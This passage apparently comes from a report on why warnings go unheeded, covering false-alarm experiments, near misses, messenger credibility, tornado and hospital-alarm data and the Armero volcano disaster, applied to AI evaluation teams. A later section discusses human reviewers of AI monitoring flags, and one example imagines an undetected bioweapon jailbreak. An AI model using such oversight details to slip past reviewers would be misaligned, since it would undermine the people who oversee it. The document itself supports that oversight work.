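| Record of the forecasts | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
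|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Many misses | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms reduced the response to a warning by 25 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. That is a small effect by the usual conventions, and much smaller than the warnings' record justified. By design, an extreme season followed 72% of warnings in the accurate group and 43% in the group with many false alarms. To someone who cared only about average winnings, protection after a warning was therefore worth about 360 points in the first group and 217 in the second. That difference of 143 points is about six times the actual reduction in offers. People may have needed more than nine seasons to learn how unreliable the warnings were, or they may have kept believing the probability on the screen.

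Misses raised offers whether or not there was a warning. Participants seem to have concluded that the forecasts understated the danger. The researchers had expected misses to make them distrust the whole system and pay less attention to its warnings, as some earlier studies had found.

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also checked whether old false alarms mattered less than recent ones. False alarms in the first three seasons lowered offers in the tenth about as much as those in the last three did, and the researchers concluded that people don't regain trust in a warning once they have lost it. But this analysis was exploratory, and people may instead have been estimating a fixed error rate, in which case they should count every false alarm equally. They might then regain trust after a longer run of accurate warnings than a ten-season game allows. LeClerc did find in another version of the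 road salting game that students who started with poor forecasts did not regain trust when the forecasts improved, but that game was also short.

These findings suggest that when a team reports evaluation results to executives, a false alarm will reduce their response to the next warning, but probably not by much. A team that keeps quiet about borderline results to protect its reputation could easily lose more through misses than it gains in trust. This holds only while executives keep reading the reports. In the first version of LeClerc's game, where 25 of the aid's 42 recommendations to salt were false alarms, students followed the aid's advice for an average of three nights before giving up on it.

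### Stating a probability

In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, telling students the probability of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms. Among students with the 20% aid, seeing the probability cut the average expected cost from $1,050 a night to $991, or by about 0.9 standard deviations. Always following the aid would have cut it to $920, so the probability closed nearly half of the gap. Students who saw the probability with the advice made the recommended choice 20% more often than students without an aid, compared with 11% for those who saw the advice alone. They also trusted the advice more, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% to reduce false alarms saved only $16 a night, which was not statistically significant.

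Across all four versions of the aid, students who saw only its advice had an average expected cost of $1,052 a night, more than the $1,000 they could have paid by ignoring the advice and salting every night. Students who saw probabilities averaged $1,002. They were still far from ideal decision-makers, but they did about as well as someone with no forecast.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, another experiment in which people chose between paying for protection and risking a loss, found a similar pattern. Probabilities were better than a flat recommendation at getting people to protect themselves. A flat recommendation conveys false certainty, so it is more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect when it proves wrong. Forecasts that gave both a recommendation and a probability kept most of the benefits of each. In a follow-up, the researchers explained how the risk figures led to the recommendation without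 giving the figures, and found little evidence that this was an adequate substitute. LeClerc had also found that explaining the aid's method to students didn't make its advice more persuasive.

One reason may be that a probability lets people decide for themselves how much risk justifies acting, whereas a recommendation doesn't show how likely the event is. If the aid recommends salting at both a 10% and a 50% risk of freezing, the student gets the same advice both times. After a few false alarms, the student has to discount all of the advice, even on nights when freezing is likely.

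In Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment, people kept using the forecast probabilities after many false alarms. The amounts they offered to pay rose with the probability about as steeply as those of people with accurate forecasts, and differences in the probability generally affected offers more than the history of false alarms did. People who had experienced many misses were less sensitive to the probability once they had a warning, and tended to offer a lot whatever it was. The experiment doesn't show what adding a probability to a warning would do, because every participant saw one.

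Telling people the probability of a danger can backfire when the danger is unlikely but still worth guarding against. In LeClerc's earlier game, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the number salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, perhaps because a 20% chance of freezing sounds safe. LeClerc proposed describing such dangers in relative terms, as doctors sometimes do. One estimate puts a smoker's risk of lung cancer at about 1.25%, which may not sound alarming but is nearly six times a non-smoker's. However, relative risks can also frighten people into precautions that aren't worth taking.

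An announcement that a model has crossed a capability threshold is close to flat advice, because executives can't learn from it whether the model only just crossed the threshold or how sure the testers are. The experiments suggest that the evaluation team should give its recommendation together with its estimate of the probability of serious harm. If the estimate is a 2% chance of catastrophe, executives could take that to mean the release is safe, so the team might also compare it with the risk from earlier models.

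However, the students' probabilities came from real forecasts of a kind meteorologists can check against thousands of past nights. An evaluation team has no such record and would have to rely on judgement. If executives later decide its figures are guesswork, probabilities may lose the advantage they had in the laboratory. A range with reasons would be more honest than a single precise number, though none of these experiments tested ranges.

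### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but, partly by luck, did not. NASA had several before it lost the space shuttle Challenger. Near misses show people how an accident could happen without their having to suffer one, but Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations waste this information by counting near misses as successes.

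In the first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager. The manager's decisions led to a successful mission in one version of the story, a near miss in another and a failure in a third. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after the near miss and the success, and significantly different ratings after the failure. They judged the manager largely by the outcome, even though only luck separated the near miss from the failure. An organisation that does this will promote people for taking risks that happened to turn out well, and won't ask them to explain what nearly went wrong.

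A second set of experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do next. Dillon and Tinsley gave participants data on how often a hazard caused failures and told some of them about earlier near misses. People who knew about the near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option.

Feeling safer after a near miss could be partly reasonable. Suppose someone thinks a hazard causes disaster either 10% or 50% of the time and considers the two rates equally likely. Their overall estimate is 30%. If they encounter the hazard once and are unharmed, the lower rate becomes more likely, and their estimate should fall to 24%. But someone who already knows the odds learns nothing about them from surviving. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this kind of updating explained their results and concluded that it didn't. People felt safer without necessarily changing their estimate of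 the probability of failure.

This complicates the advice to state a probability. A number helped the students in the road-salting experiment, but it may not stop a near miss from reassuring people if they can accept the number and still feel safe. An executive could agree that a release carries a 5% chance of serious harm and still be comfortable with it because the last three releases went well.

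Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* describes later research by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin on floods and hurricanes. Both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

But a near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes between a disaster that did not occur and a disaster that almost happened. Suppose a storm brings down a tree a metre from a house. One owner sees the undamaged house as a sign of resilience and stays at home for the next storm. Another pictures the tree coming through the bedroom ceiling, sees the event as a sign of vulnerability, and leaves. Tinsley and colleagues found that people who took the resilient view underestimated later dangers and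 made riskier choices, while the vulnerable view counteracted this and encouraged precautions. They found this pattern in decisions about evacuating for a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

The facts can be identical in the two cases, so publishing more facts won't necessarily bring people into agreement. According to a PreventionWeb article about the research, people with different near-miss experiences will judge the same statistics on cost and risk differently.

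AI developers are likely to have many near misses. Suppose an evaluation team discovers a jailbreak that would have let anyone get help with a biological weapon from a model that has been public for three months, and there is no sign that anyone used it. Executives could easily take this as evidence that few people want to misuse the model. The experiments suggest that the team should explain what prevented the harm. If people tried the jailbreak and a second safeguard stopped them, the system was resilient. If nobody found it, the company was lucky, and the report should describe what a malicious user could have done in those three months.

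The team could make almost anything look frightening this way, and executives would be right to resist that. The vulnerable reading is not always correct. A model that fails at the last step of a simulated attack might have been close to succeeding, or it might lack an ability that it won't gain for years. Tinsley and colleagues show how to make people more cautious, but a team needs evidence about the cause of the near miss to know whether caution is warranted.

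The ratings experiment also suggests that if a manager overrules an evaluation team and nothing bad happens, colleagues will probably remember the decision as a good one. If the company recorded the reasons for a release and the estimated risk before the outcome was known, it could judge the decision on more than the outcome.

### Messengers

The deaf effect is a decision-maker's failure to hear or act on a report that a project is in trouble. Mark Keil and Daniel Robey coined the term after studying auditors who had found serious problems in software projects but could not get their organisations to respond. Other researchers then tried to reproduce the effect in role-playing experiments, where they could vary who delivered the report.

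Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) varied the auditor's credibility in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*. People who received bad news from a more credible auditor considered it more relevant, and those who considered it relevant were more willing to abandon the failing course of action. The auditor's gender also affected how relevant the news seemed.

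*A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) describes a second experiment, which comes close to the position of an AI executive before a release. In it, 105 undergraduates played project leaders who had just learned that a new computer system had serious problems. Senior management was pressing them to put the system into use, but they could hold it back for more testing. The experiment varied the credibility of the person reporting the problems and whether reporting them was part of that person's job. Both affected how relevant the warning seemed, as did the leader's own sense of the risk. Leaders who found the warning relevant were more willing to hold the system back. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) reports the same pattern, with people disregarding reporters who lacked credibility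 or a formal duty to report.

The project leaders gave less weight to warnings from people who had no formal duty to report, which is odd in theory. Someone who reports a problem without being paid to do so often takes a personal risk, so a careful listener should give the warning extra weight, as they would a company's statement against its own interest. The leaders may have assumed that people outside the reporting role knew less about the project, which would be a sensible reason to discount their warnings. But they may also have used job titles as a shortcut to decide what deserved their attention. In a real company, this would silence engineers who notice a danger that nobody assigned them to look for.

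Managers can ignore a risk warning even when it comes from an internal auditor, who is credible and whose job is to give such warnings. In *Deaf Effect for Risk Warnings*, Nuijten (2012) set out to explain why. One possible reason is that managers see the auditor as someone who has come to expose their mistakes.

In two experiments, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016, *Collaborative partner or opponent*) found that when people saw the messenger as a partner, they considered the warning more relevant, thought the project riskier and were less willing to continue than when they saw the messenger as an opponent. Some of this difference is rational, since an opponent may gain from making a project look bad. But an opponent can also be right, and a manager who stops listening to one won't learn what that person knows.

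The benefit of having a partner as messenger shrank when the researchers described the outcomes as losses instead of gains, probably because people tend to gamble when all their options look like losses. LeClerc recounts the best-known demonstration, by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which 600 people face a deadly disease. Given a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. But 78% chose to gamble when the same options were described as 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die. Stopping a project usually looks like a certain loss, so even a trusted colleague may struggle to persuade a manager who sees it that way.

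A manager's sense of control also matters, though the evidence is less straightforward. Nuijten and colleagues found that the messenger's standing made more difference when people felt highly in control of the project. *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2009) found that the deaf effect was more common when people had an illusion of control or believed that the organisation was highly politicised. Together, these results suggest that managers who feel in control are generally harder to warn, but may listen to someone they consider to be on their side.

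An evaluation team could apply these findings in three ways, though all three are inferences from experiments about software projects. It could get the company to put the team's duty to report dangerous results in writing, so that executives don't treat its warnings as interference. It could work with product teams early and bring possible safeguards along with the bad news. It could also present a delay as protecting something, such as customers' trust, because executives who see only lost revenue may prefer to take the risk.

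A testing team that becomes a partner to the product managers and depends on their goodwill may start to soften its findings, and executives might then listen carefully to a warning that is no longer accurate. Outside testers face less of that pressure, but a developer may see them as opponents, especially if they publish their results. The experiments kept the problem fixed and changed the messenger, so they can't show how a messenger's relationship with the recipient would change what the messenger is willing to report. A developer might do best to have both kinds of tester, with the internal team explaining the outside team's findings to executives who would otherwise dismiss them.

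### From the laboratory to the boardroom

These experiments have a great advantage over field studies because the researchers chose who got which warning. Places with many false tornado warnings can also differ from other places in housing, incomes and weather. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that more people die where false alarms are common, but such differences could partly explain that result. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues assigned people to the three forecast systems in rotation, so the groups were alike in other respects and the false alarms must have caused the lower offers.

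The experiments provide weaker evidence about the steps between cause and effect. In the deaf effect studies, researchers set the messenger's credibility but only measured how relevant people found the warning. A project leader might decide to go ahead first and then call the warning irrelevant to justify the decision.

The stakes were also tiny. A successful student won a few dollars, and the average participant in the UK experiment earned £4.95, including a fixed £2, for about a quarter of an hour. Executives deciding whether to delay a model worth billions would think harder and could hire people to check the evidence, but they would also have far stronger motives to find fault with it. It isn't obvious whether the extra scrutiny or the stronger motives would matter more, so the size of an effect in the laboratory is a poor guide to its size in a company.

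In addition, the person who paid for road salt also paid the penalty for ice, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous model bears only part of the harm from an attack. None of the experiments on false alarms divided the losses this way, so they provide little evidence about the fifth prediction, that people who pay for precautions demand more proof than those exposed to the harm.

Participants in the false alarm experiments also found out after every round whether the warning had been right. AI developers often never find out. This could weaken the cry-wolf effect, since executives would rarely see clear proof of a false alarm, or strengthen it, if they count every month without an incident as evidence against the team that gave the warning. The near-miss experiments make the second possibility more plausible, because participants treated a lucky escape as a success even when told that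 luck had played a part.

Most participants were students or members of the public. This matters less for the near-miss findings, because NASA staff and professional risk experts made the same mistakes as everyone else. It is less clear that the false-alarm findings apply to professionals who deal with warnings every day, since they might learn an alarm's true error rate or grow tired of it.

The larger gap is that participants decided alone. They could not ask for a second test or see what a rival was doing, and they did not have to defend their choice to a board. The PreventionWeb article calls for research on which view would prevail in a group where some members had experienced a near miss as a sign of resilience and others as a sign of vulnerability. In a company, this could depend on which members have the authority to approve the release.

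## Field data on weather warnings and hospital alarms

About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, though the share varies by county. The National Weather Service issues the warnings and records whether a tornado followed each one, so researchers can check whether people respond less in places where warnings are often wrong, when their lives are at stake rather than a few dollars. Hospital staff are also well studied. They hear far more alarms than any householder, and answering them is part of the job.

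### Casualties where false alarms are common

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, looked for a cry-wolf effect in casualty records from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. If false alarms discourage people from sheltering, a tornado should hurt more people in an area with a high false alarm ratio than the same tornado would where the ratio is low.

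*The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes* describes a later version of Simmons and Sutter's analysis, which combined the national tornado archive with the Weather Service's warning records and census data on the counties each tornado crossed. The regression controlled for the tornado's strength, the length of its path, and the month, day of the week and time of day. It also controlled for the local population's economic and demographic characteristics, whether a warning was in effect, and how early it came. Most tornadoes hurt nobody, and 228 of the roughly 50,000 between 1950 and 2007 caused two thirds of the deaths, so Simmons and Sutter used statistical models designed for counts with many zeros.

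In the earlier version of the study, raising the local false alarm ratio by one standard deviation was estimated to increase expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect held when the ratio was calculated over different areas and periods. The later version gave smaller estimates of 10% for deaths and 9% for injuries.

Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, found a similar effect in data from 1998 to 2017. They controlled for the number of people in the tornado's path, the share living in mobile homes, the tornado's energy and whether there was a warning. Their estimate implies about 6% more casualties for every ten-percentage-point increase in the false alarm ratio, with an uncertainty range of about 3% to 9%. The result was almost the same when they used only tornadoes since October 2007, none of which were in Simmons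 and Sutter's data.

Neither analysis includes direct observations of people ignoring warnings, and places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for other reasons. Sutter (2012) found that tornado casualties differ systematically between television markets, and that fewer people die in markets where stations put more resources into weather coverage. If those markets also have fewer false alarms, a regression could attribute lives saved by television coverage to the lower false alarm ratio.

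Cho and Kurdzo's estimate has two further weaknesses. They calculated each area's false alarm ratio over many years, so it includes false alarms that came too late to influence how people responded to a given tornado. They also assume that a high ratio raises casualties by the same percentage whether or not the tornado had a warning, but a cry-wolf effect should appear mainly when there is a warning to ignore. If the ratio predicted casualties equally well for tornadoes that had no warning, something else about those places would probably explain the link.

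Casualties also depend on whether people have somewhere safe to go. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on one day in January 2017. The survivors had followed the threat closely and tried to respond to it, even though the local forecast office issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day, which could have made them complacent. Many had no safe place to shelter. Eleven of the dead were in two mobile home parks, neither of which had a storm shelter. The researchers could not interview the people who died, and survivors may remember themselves as more attentive than they were, but a death during a warning does not prove that the person ignored it.

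### What people say they do

Surveys get closer to behaviour by asking people how they responded, though their results conflict.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within a few weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. They asked people what they had done and how common false alarms were in their area, and looked up each county's actual false alarm ratio over three years. Most of the counties had a ratio above 50%, but 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10.

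A county's actual false alarm ratio predicted what people did, but their impressions of the ratio did not. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the actual ratio, the odds that someone took any protective action fell by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering, compared with doing nothing, fell by about 39%. Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence linking the ratio to people's behaviour, and urged caution in interpreting it.

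This result calls for caution because the 804 respondents lived in only 17 places, so the analysis had at most 17 different false alarm ratios to compare. The researchers did not control for storm severity. Two of the 17 events were false alarms, and the ratios counted warnings from the year of the event. In those two counties, the false alarm raised the ratio and also gave people less reason to shelter, which would produce the reported pattern even if nobody had learned to distrust warnings. Only 11% of the people the researchers tried to reach took part, and 31% of respondents were over 65, about twice the share in their counties.

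Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern US and reached the opposite conclusion. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, but the actual average for their counties was about 87%. Their guesses did not correlate with the actual false alarm ratio, which also did not predict whether they reported taking action after a past warning. At the 95% confidence level, the odds of acting fell by at most 6% for each ten-percentage-point rise in the ratio, a third of the fall that Trainor and colleagues estimated.

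People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action, and so were people who thought warnings were more accurate. Interest in the weather may explain these seemingly contradictory results, because people who follow it closely may notice more false alarms, value the warnings more and shelter more often. If so, the results are weak evidence of how false alarms affect people.

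Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, asked people in a large regional survey how they would respond to a hypothetical warning. People who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves. The researchers also compared these perceptions with official records and found that they partly reflected the system's actual performance. The other two surveys, by contrast, found little or no connection between perceived and actual false alarms.

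| Study | False alarms | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual local ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio is higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual and perceived | Action reported within weeks | Less action where the actual ratio is higher; no link with the perceived one |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived errors, compared with official records | Intended response to a hypothetical warning | Perceived errors reduce trust, which reduces the intended response |
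| Lim and colleagues | Actual and perceived | Action recalled from a past warning | No link with the actual ratio; slightly more action where the perceived one is higher |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Stated intentions are a poor guide to behavior, because people can state them without having to wake the children or leave work. Lim and colleagues' respondents were also inconsistent about their intentions. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said they would be more critical of them, so some people must have agreed with at least parts of both statements. Memory is also unreliable, a problem Trainor and colleagues reduced by calling people soon after the event.

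It is harder to explain how a ratio that people misjudge so badly could change their behaviour. People might learn from experience without counting, and gradually become slower to respond to sirens. The actual ratio could also be a proxy for something else about the county. In Trainor and colleagues' sample, counties with higher ratios also had more tornadoes and more non-white respondents, and people there trusted their local weather providers less, though all these links were weak.

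### Close calls

The studies also assume that people count false alarms the same way the Weather Service does. Officially, a warning is false if no tornado occurred, if nobody could confirm one, or if the tornado struck outside the warned area or period. A tornado that passes a mile outside the warned area therefore counts the same as no tornado at all.

*False alarms and close calls*, by Barnes and colleagues, proposes treating warning accuracy as a continuum. A perfect warning covers the right place at the right time. Other warnings cover too much or too little, with complete false alarms at one extreme and complete misses at the other. A close call is a warning that was officially wrong even though the threat was real, such as a funnel cloud that never touched the ground.

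Suppose, with invented figures, that an office issues 100 tornado warnings and 75 are officially false alarms. If 35 of those 75 were close calls, a resident who doesn't count close calls as false alarms would put the false alarm ratio at 40%. A neighbour who counts every warning that didn't bring a tornado to their own street might put it at nearly 100%. Both remember the warnings correctly, but their figures differ from the official 75% because they define a false alarm differently.

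Many people seem to make this distinction. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them accused forecasters of lying. About 7% thought of a siren test or malfunction, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. These definitions don't clearly explain people's estimates. People who defined false alarms as unjustified warnings gave higher estimates in a simple comparison, but lower ones once the researchers controlled for other factors.

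The official count can also miss improvements that matter to the public. Until October 2007, the Weather Service warned whole counties, so a single tornado could make a warning count as a hit even if most of the people warned were never in danger. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under these warnings. The Service then began drawing warning areas around individual storms. According to Cho and Kurdzo, the average warned area shrank by 59%, but the false alarm ratio fell only from 76% to 72%. A household in the path of few storms would have noticed a much larger improvement than the change in that ratio suggests.

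A developer that kept a single count of false alarms would have the same problem, because it would treat a model that needed one more tool to carry out a cyberattack the same as a model that scored well only because of a faulty test. Executives should become more sceptical of the testers if the test was faulty, but have little reason to if the model was only one tool short.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

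In 2011, a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri. The Weather Service found that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Forecasters across the country then became more reluctant to warn. Between 2011 and 2015, the false alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, but the share of tornadoes they detected fell from 75% to 58%.

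*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) traces this change to 2012. The paper distinguishes the quality of a warning system, which better radar can improve, from its threshold for issuing a warning. Brooks told The Christian Science Monitor that forecasters' skill had not changed and that they had only raised their threshold. For tornadoes with an advance warning, the average lead time also fell, from 18.8 minutes before 2012 to 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016.

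Cho and Kurdzo's estimates give a rough idea of whether this was worthwhile. Lowering the false alarm ratio by three points would reduce casualties by a little under 2%. In their model, a warning reduces a tornado's casualties by about 55%, so cutting the share of tornadoes with warnings from 75% to 58% would raise casualties by about 16%. The 16% figure overstates the harm, because most of the additional misses were weak tornadoes, which kill few people. But the gain from fewer false alarms is so small that even a modest number of serious misses would cancel it out. The laboratory experiments also found little benefit from warning less often.

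The weather data are consistent with a modest cry-wolf effect. Cho and Kurdzo's figure works out to about 9% more casualties for a 15-point rise in the false alarm ratio, which is one standard deviation across Lim and colleagues' respondents. This is close to Simmons and Sutter's later estimates. The true effect could be smaller, or zero, if areas with high false alarm ratios are more dangerous for reasons the researchers didn't measure. It is unlikely to be so large that people ignore warnings altogether, because most tornado warnings are false and they still appear to prevent about half of the casualties that would otherwise occur.

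That finding applies to people who receive a few warnings a year. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys each had about 13 tornado warnings over five years, and sheltering during a warning takes less than an hour.

### Hospital monitors

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, breathing and blood oxygen, and triggers an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors at 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent, but there were still 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the nearly 13,000 abnormal heart rhythm alarms that the researchers examined, 89% were false.

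Clinicians in these conditions may develop alarm fatigue, a tendency to answer alarms slowly or not at all. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) tested for it in *Association between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and classified each alarm by whether it required action. An accurate alarm may not require any, such as when a child's heart rate crosses the limit for a few harmless seconds. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ordinary ward required no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one.

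A larger study at the same hospital did not find this effect. In *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2017) analysed 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 required action. Nurses typically took about 10 minutes to respond. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to their response time.

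The type of alarm mattered much more. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in about 1 minute. Response times were 5.5 minutes for patients who had already had an alarm that required action, and 10.7 minutes for those who had not. Nurses were also faster when no family member was at the bedside to call for help. This looks more like sensible prioritisation than exhaustion, since the nurses were using what they knew about each patient to decide which alarms could wait. But response times also grew by about 15% with each hour of the shift, which is harder to explain as good judgement.

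Both studies compared nurses in ordinary working conditions, so a busy shift could have caused both the additional alarms and the slower responses. The second study also had little variation in its data. If nearly every alarm is unnecessary, nurses may already have learned to wait, and a few more unnecessary alarms in the last two hours would not teach them anything new. So the absence of a short-term effect doesn't rule out a large long-term one.

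*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) describes a heart unit that widened its heart-rate limits and stopped using alarms that switched themselves off, so that a nurse had to come and deal with each remaining heart-rate alarm. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000. Staff reported no resulting harm to patients, but the project had no control group, and a single unit would be unlikely to reveal a rare harm.

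Bonafide and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial, *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, on eight hospital units. At daily meetings, staff on four of the units discussed the patients with the most alarms and looked for ways to reduce those alarms. These patients had 97 fewer alarms a day than patients the staff did not discuss. But the meetings covered less than one patient per unit per day, so the units' overall alarm rates barely changed. The trial measured the number of alarms, not how quickly nurses responded, so it can't show whether cutting false alarms makes people take the remaining ones more seriously.

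### Staff who watch AI systems

An executive who receives a few evaluation results a year is in some ways like a householder, because alarms are rare and there is time to discuss each one. Developers also use automated monitors, which check what AI systems are doing and flag suspicious behaviour. The people who review these flags are more like nurses.

Suppose a monitor checks a million AI sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless sessions. Reviewers would receive about 1,009 flags a day. Because dangerous sessions are rare, 99% of the flags would be false, which matches the share of unnecessary alarms on the children's ward. Reviewing the flags at five minutes each would take 84 hours, a full working day for more than ten people.

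The hospital evidence suggests that reviewers would cope by prioritising. They could do this well if the monitor showed how serious each flag was and what the same system had done before, as a nurse knows which child has already had problems, but badly if every flag looked alike. A developer could also reduce the number of flags by widening limits that rarely catch anything serious, as the heart unit did, but it would need to check that the discarded flags were harmless.

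A nurse can usually tell whether an alarm was real by looking at the patient. A reviewer reading a long record of an AI system's actions may not be able to tell whether a flag was correct, and may never find out about a mistake. Reviewers could then get faster at dismissing flags without getting better at judging them. A developer could measure this by planting known examples of dangerous behaviour among the flags and recording how many the reviewers catch and how long they take.

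Reviewers' working conditions also affect what executives know. If a tired reviewer dismisses a true alarm, the executives who could act on it never learn there was one. The weather studies can't show this failure, because tornado warnings go directly to the people in danger.

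## Case histories of agencies and companies that were warned

Unlike tornado warnings, warnings about volcanoes, epidemics and spacecraft usually go to officials or managers, who decide for everyone else, as AI executives do. These decisions are too rare to produce statistics like those on tornadoes, but investigators have reconstructed some of them in detail.

| Case | Who warned whom | Cost of acting | Decision | What followed |
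|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevado del Ruiz, Colombia, 1985 | Government geologists warned Congress and local officials | Emptying a town, perhaps for months | No evacuation before the eruption | About 22,000 deaths in one town |
| La Soufrière, Guadeloupe, 1976 | Volcanologists warned the French authorities | Four months away from home for more than 60,000 people | Evacuation | The eruption stayed small |
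| Swine flu, US, 1976 | Government scientists warned the president | $135 million, plus any side effects | Vaccination for everyone | No pandemic |
| Challenger, US, 1986 | A contractor's engineers warned their managers and NASA | A delay of hours or days | Launch | Seven deaths |

### Two volcanoes

In December 1984, climbers on Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, began reporting earthquakes and plumes of gas. The United Nations sent a scientist, John Tomblin, who inspected the volcano in March 1985 and recommended seismographs, a map of the areas at risk and an emergency plan. The first seismographs, installed that July, recorded 5 to 20 earthquakes a day in August, according to *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness* (National Academies Press). INGEOMINAS, the national geological institute, pointed out that such earthquakes had accompanied large eruptions about 25% of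 the time.

An eruption of Ruiz would melt part of its ice, and the water would pick up soil and rocks as it rushed down the river valleys, forming mudflows. INGEOMINAS finished its first risk map on October 7 and put the chance of catastrophic mudflows at 100% if the volcano erupted. The map showed mud covering the whole town of Armero. A mudflow had crossed the same ground in 1845 and killed 1,000 people, but nobody alive could remember it. In 1985 the Colombian Civil Defense published a booklet on disasters that described about a dozen hazards but left out volcanoes.

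Members of Congress complained that the geologists and the Civil Defense might scare the public, and some feared that people would panic if they knew the real risk. Investigators later found no sign of public fear. The government was also unwilling to accept the economic and political harm from an early evacuation or a false alarm. The Civil Defense did spend 5.3 million pesos on preparations, including radios, gas masks and body bags. PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability* puts the eventual damage at 34.94 billion pesos, more than 6,000 times as much.

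An early evacuation would have been disruptive because nobody knew when to begin it. If the 25% risk was spread evenly over a year, the chance of an eruption on any one night was about 0.07%. With 22,000 lives at stake, each night of evacuation would have saved about 15 lives on average. That would justify a great deal of disruption, but officials would have had to keep the town empty for months, with a three in four chance that no large eruption would come.

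On November 13 the decision about whether to evacuate became much easier. Ruiz threw up a column of ash at about 3 p.m., and two hours later ash was falling on Armero. People needed to leave for a night rather than for months, and many could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. National Academies Press' *The Warning Period* reports that the regional director of INGEOMINAS recommended preparing to evacuate, and that the regional emergency committee, which happened to be meeting at 5 p.m., agreed on which towns were in danger. The Red Cross reportedly radioed an evacuation order to Armero at about 7:30. In Armero, radio announcers and a priest were telling people to stay calm and indoors.

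The main eruption began just after 9 p.m. The regional director of the Civil Defense heard of it at about 9:45 and tried to order an evacuation, but could not reach Armero by radio. An official in a nearby town got through and advised a colleague in Armero to leave. The mud arrived some time after 11, so local officials may have had as much as an hour and three quarters to raise the alarm. The mayor reportedly expected the mud to move slowly and leave plenty of time. By some accounts, it swept him away while he was saying over his ham radio that he didn't think there was much danger.

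Before November 13, the obstacle was the burden that acting would impose. That night, the obstacles were that people misunderstood the danger and nobody had arranged how to pass an evacuation order to the public. The regional committee had planned to work on those arrangements on November 15. Prediction 4 was that people act sooner when an action imposes little burden, is reversible and has been specified in advance. Armero suggests that a small burden does little good if nobody has specified the action. But the investigators doubted that a vague order to walk out into a dark, stormy night would have worked before anyone had seen the mudflows. Their accounts of the evening also conflict, and many of the people who could have settled the details died.

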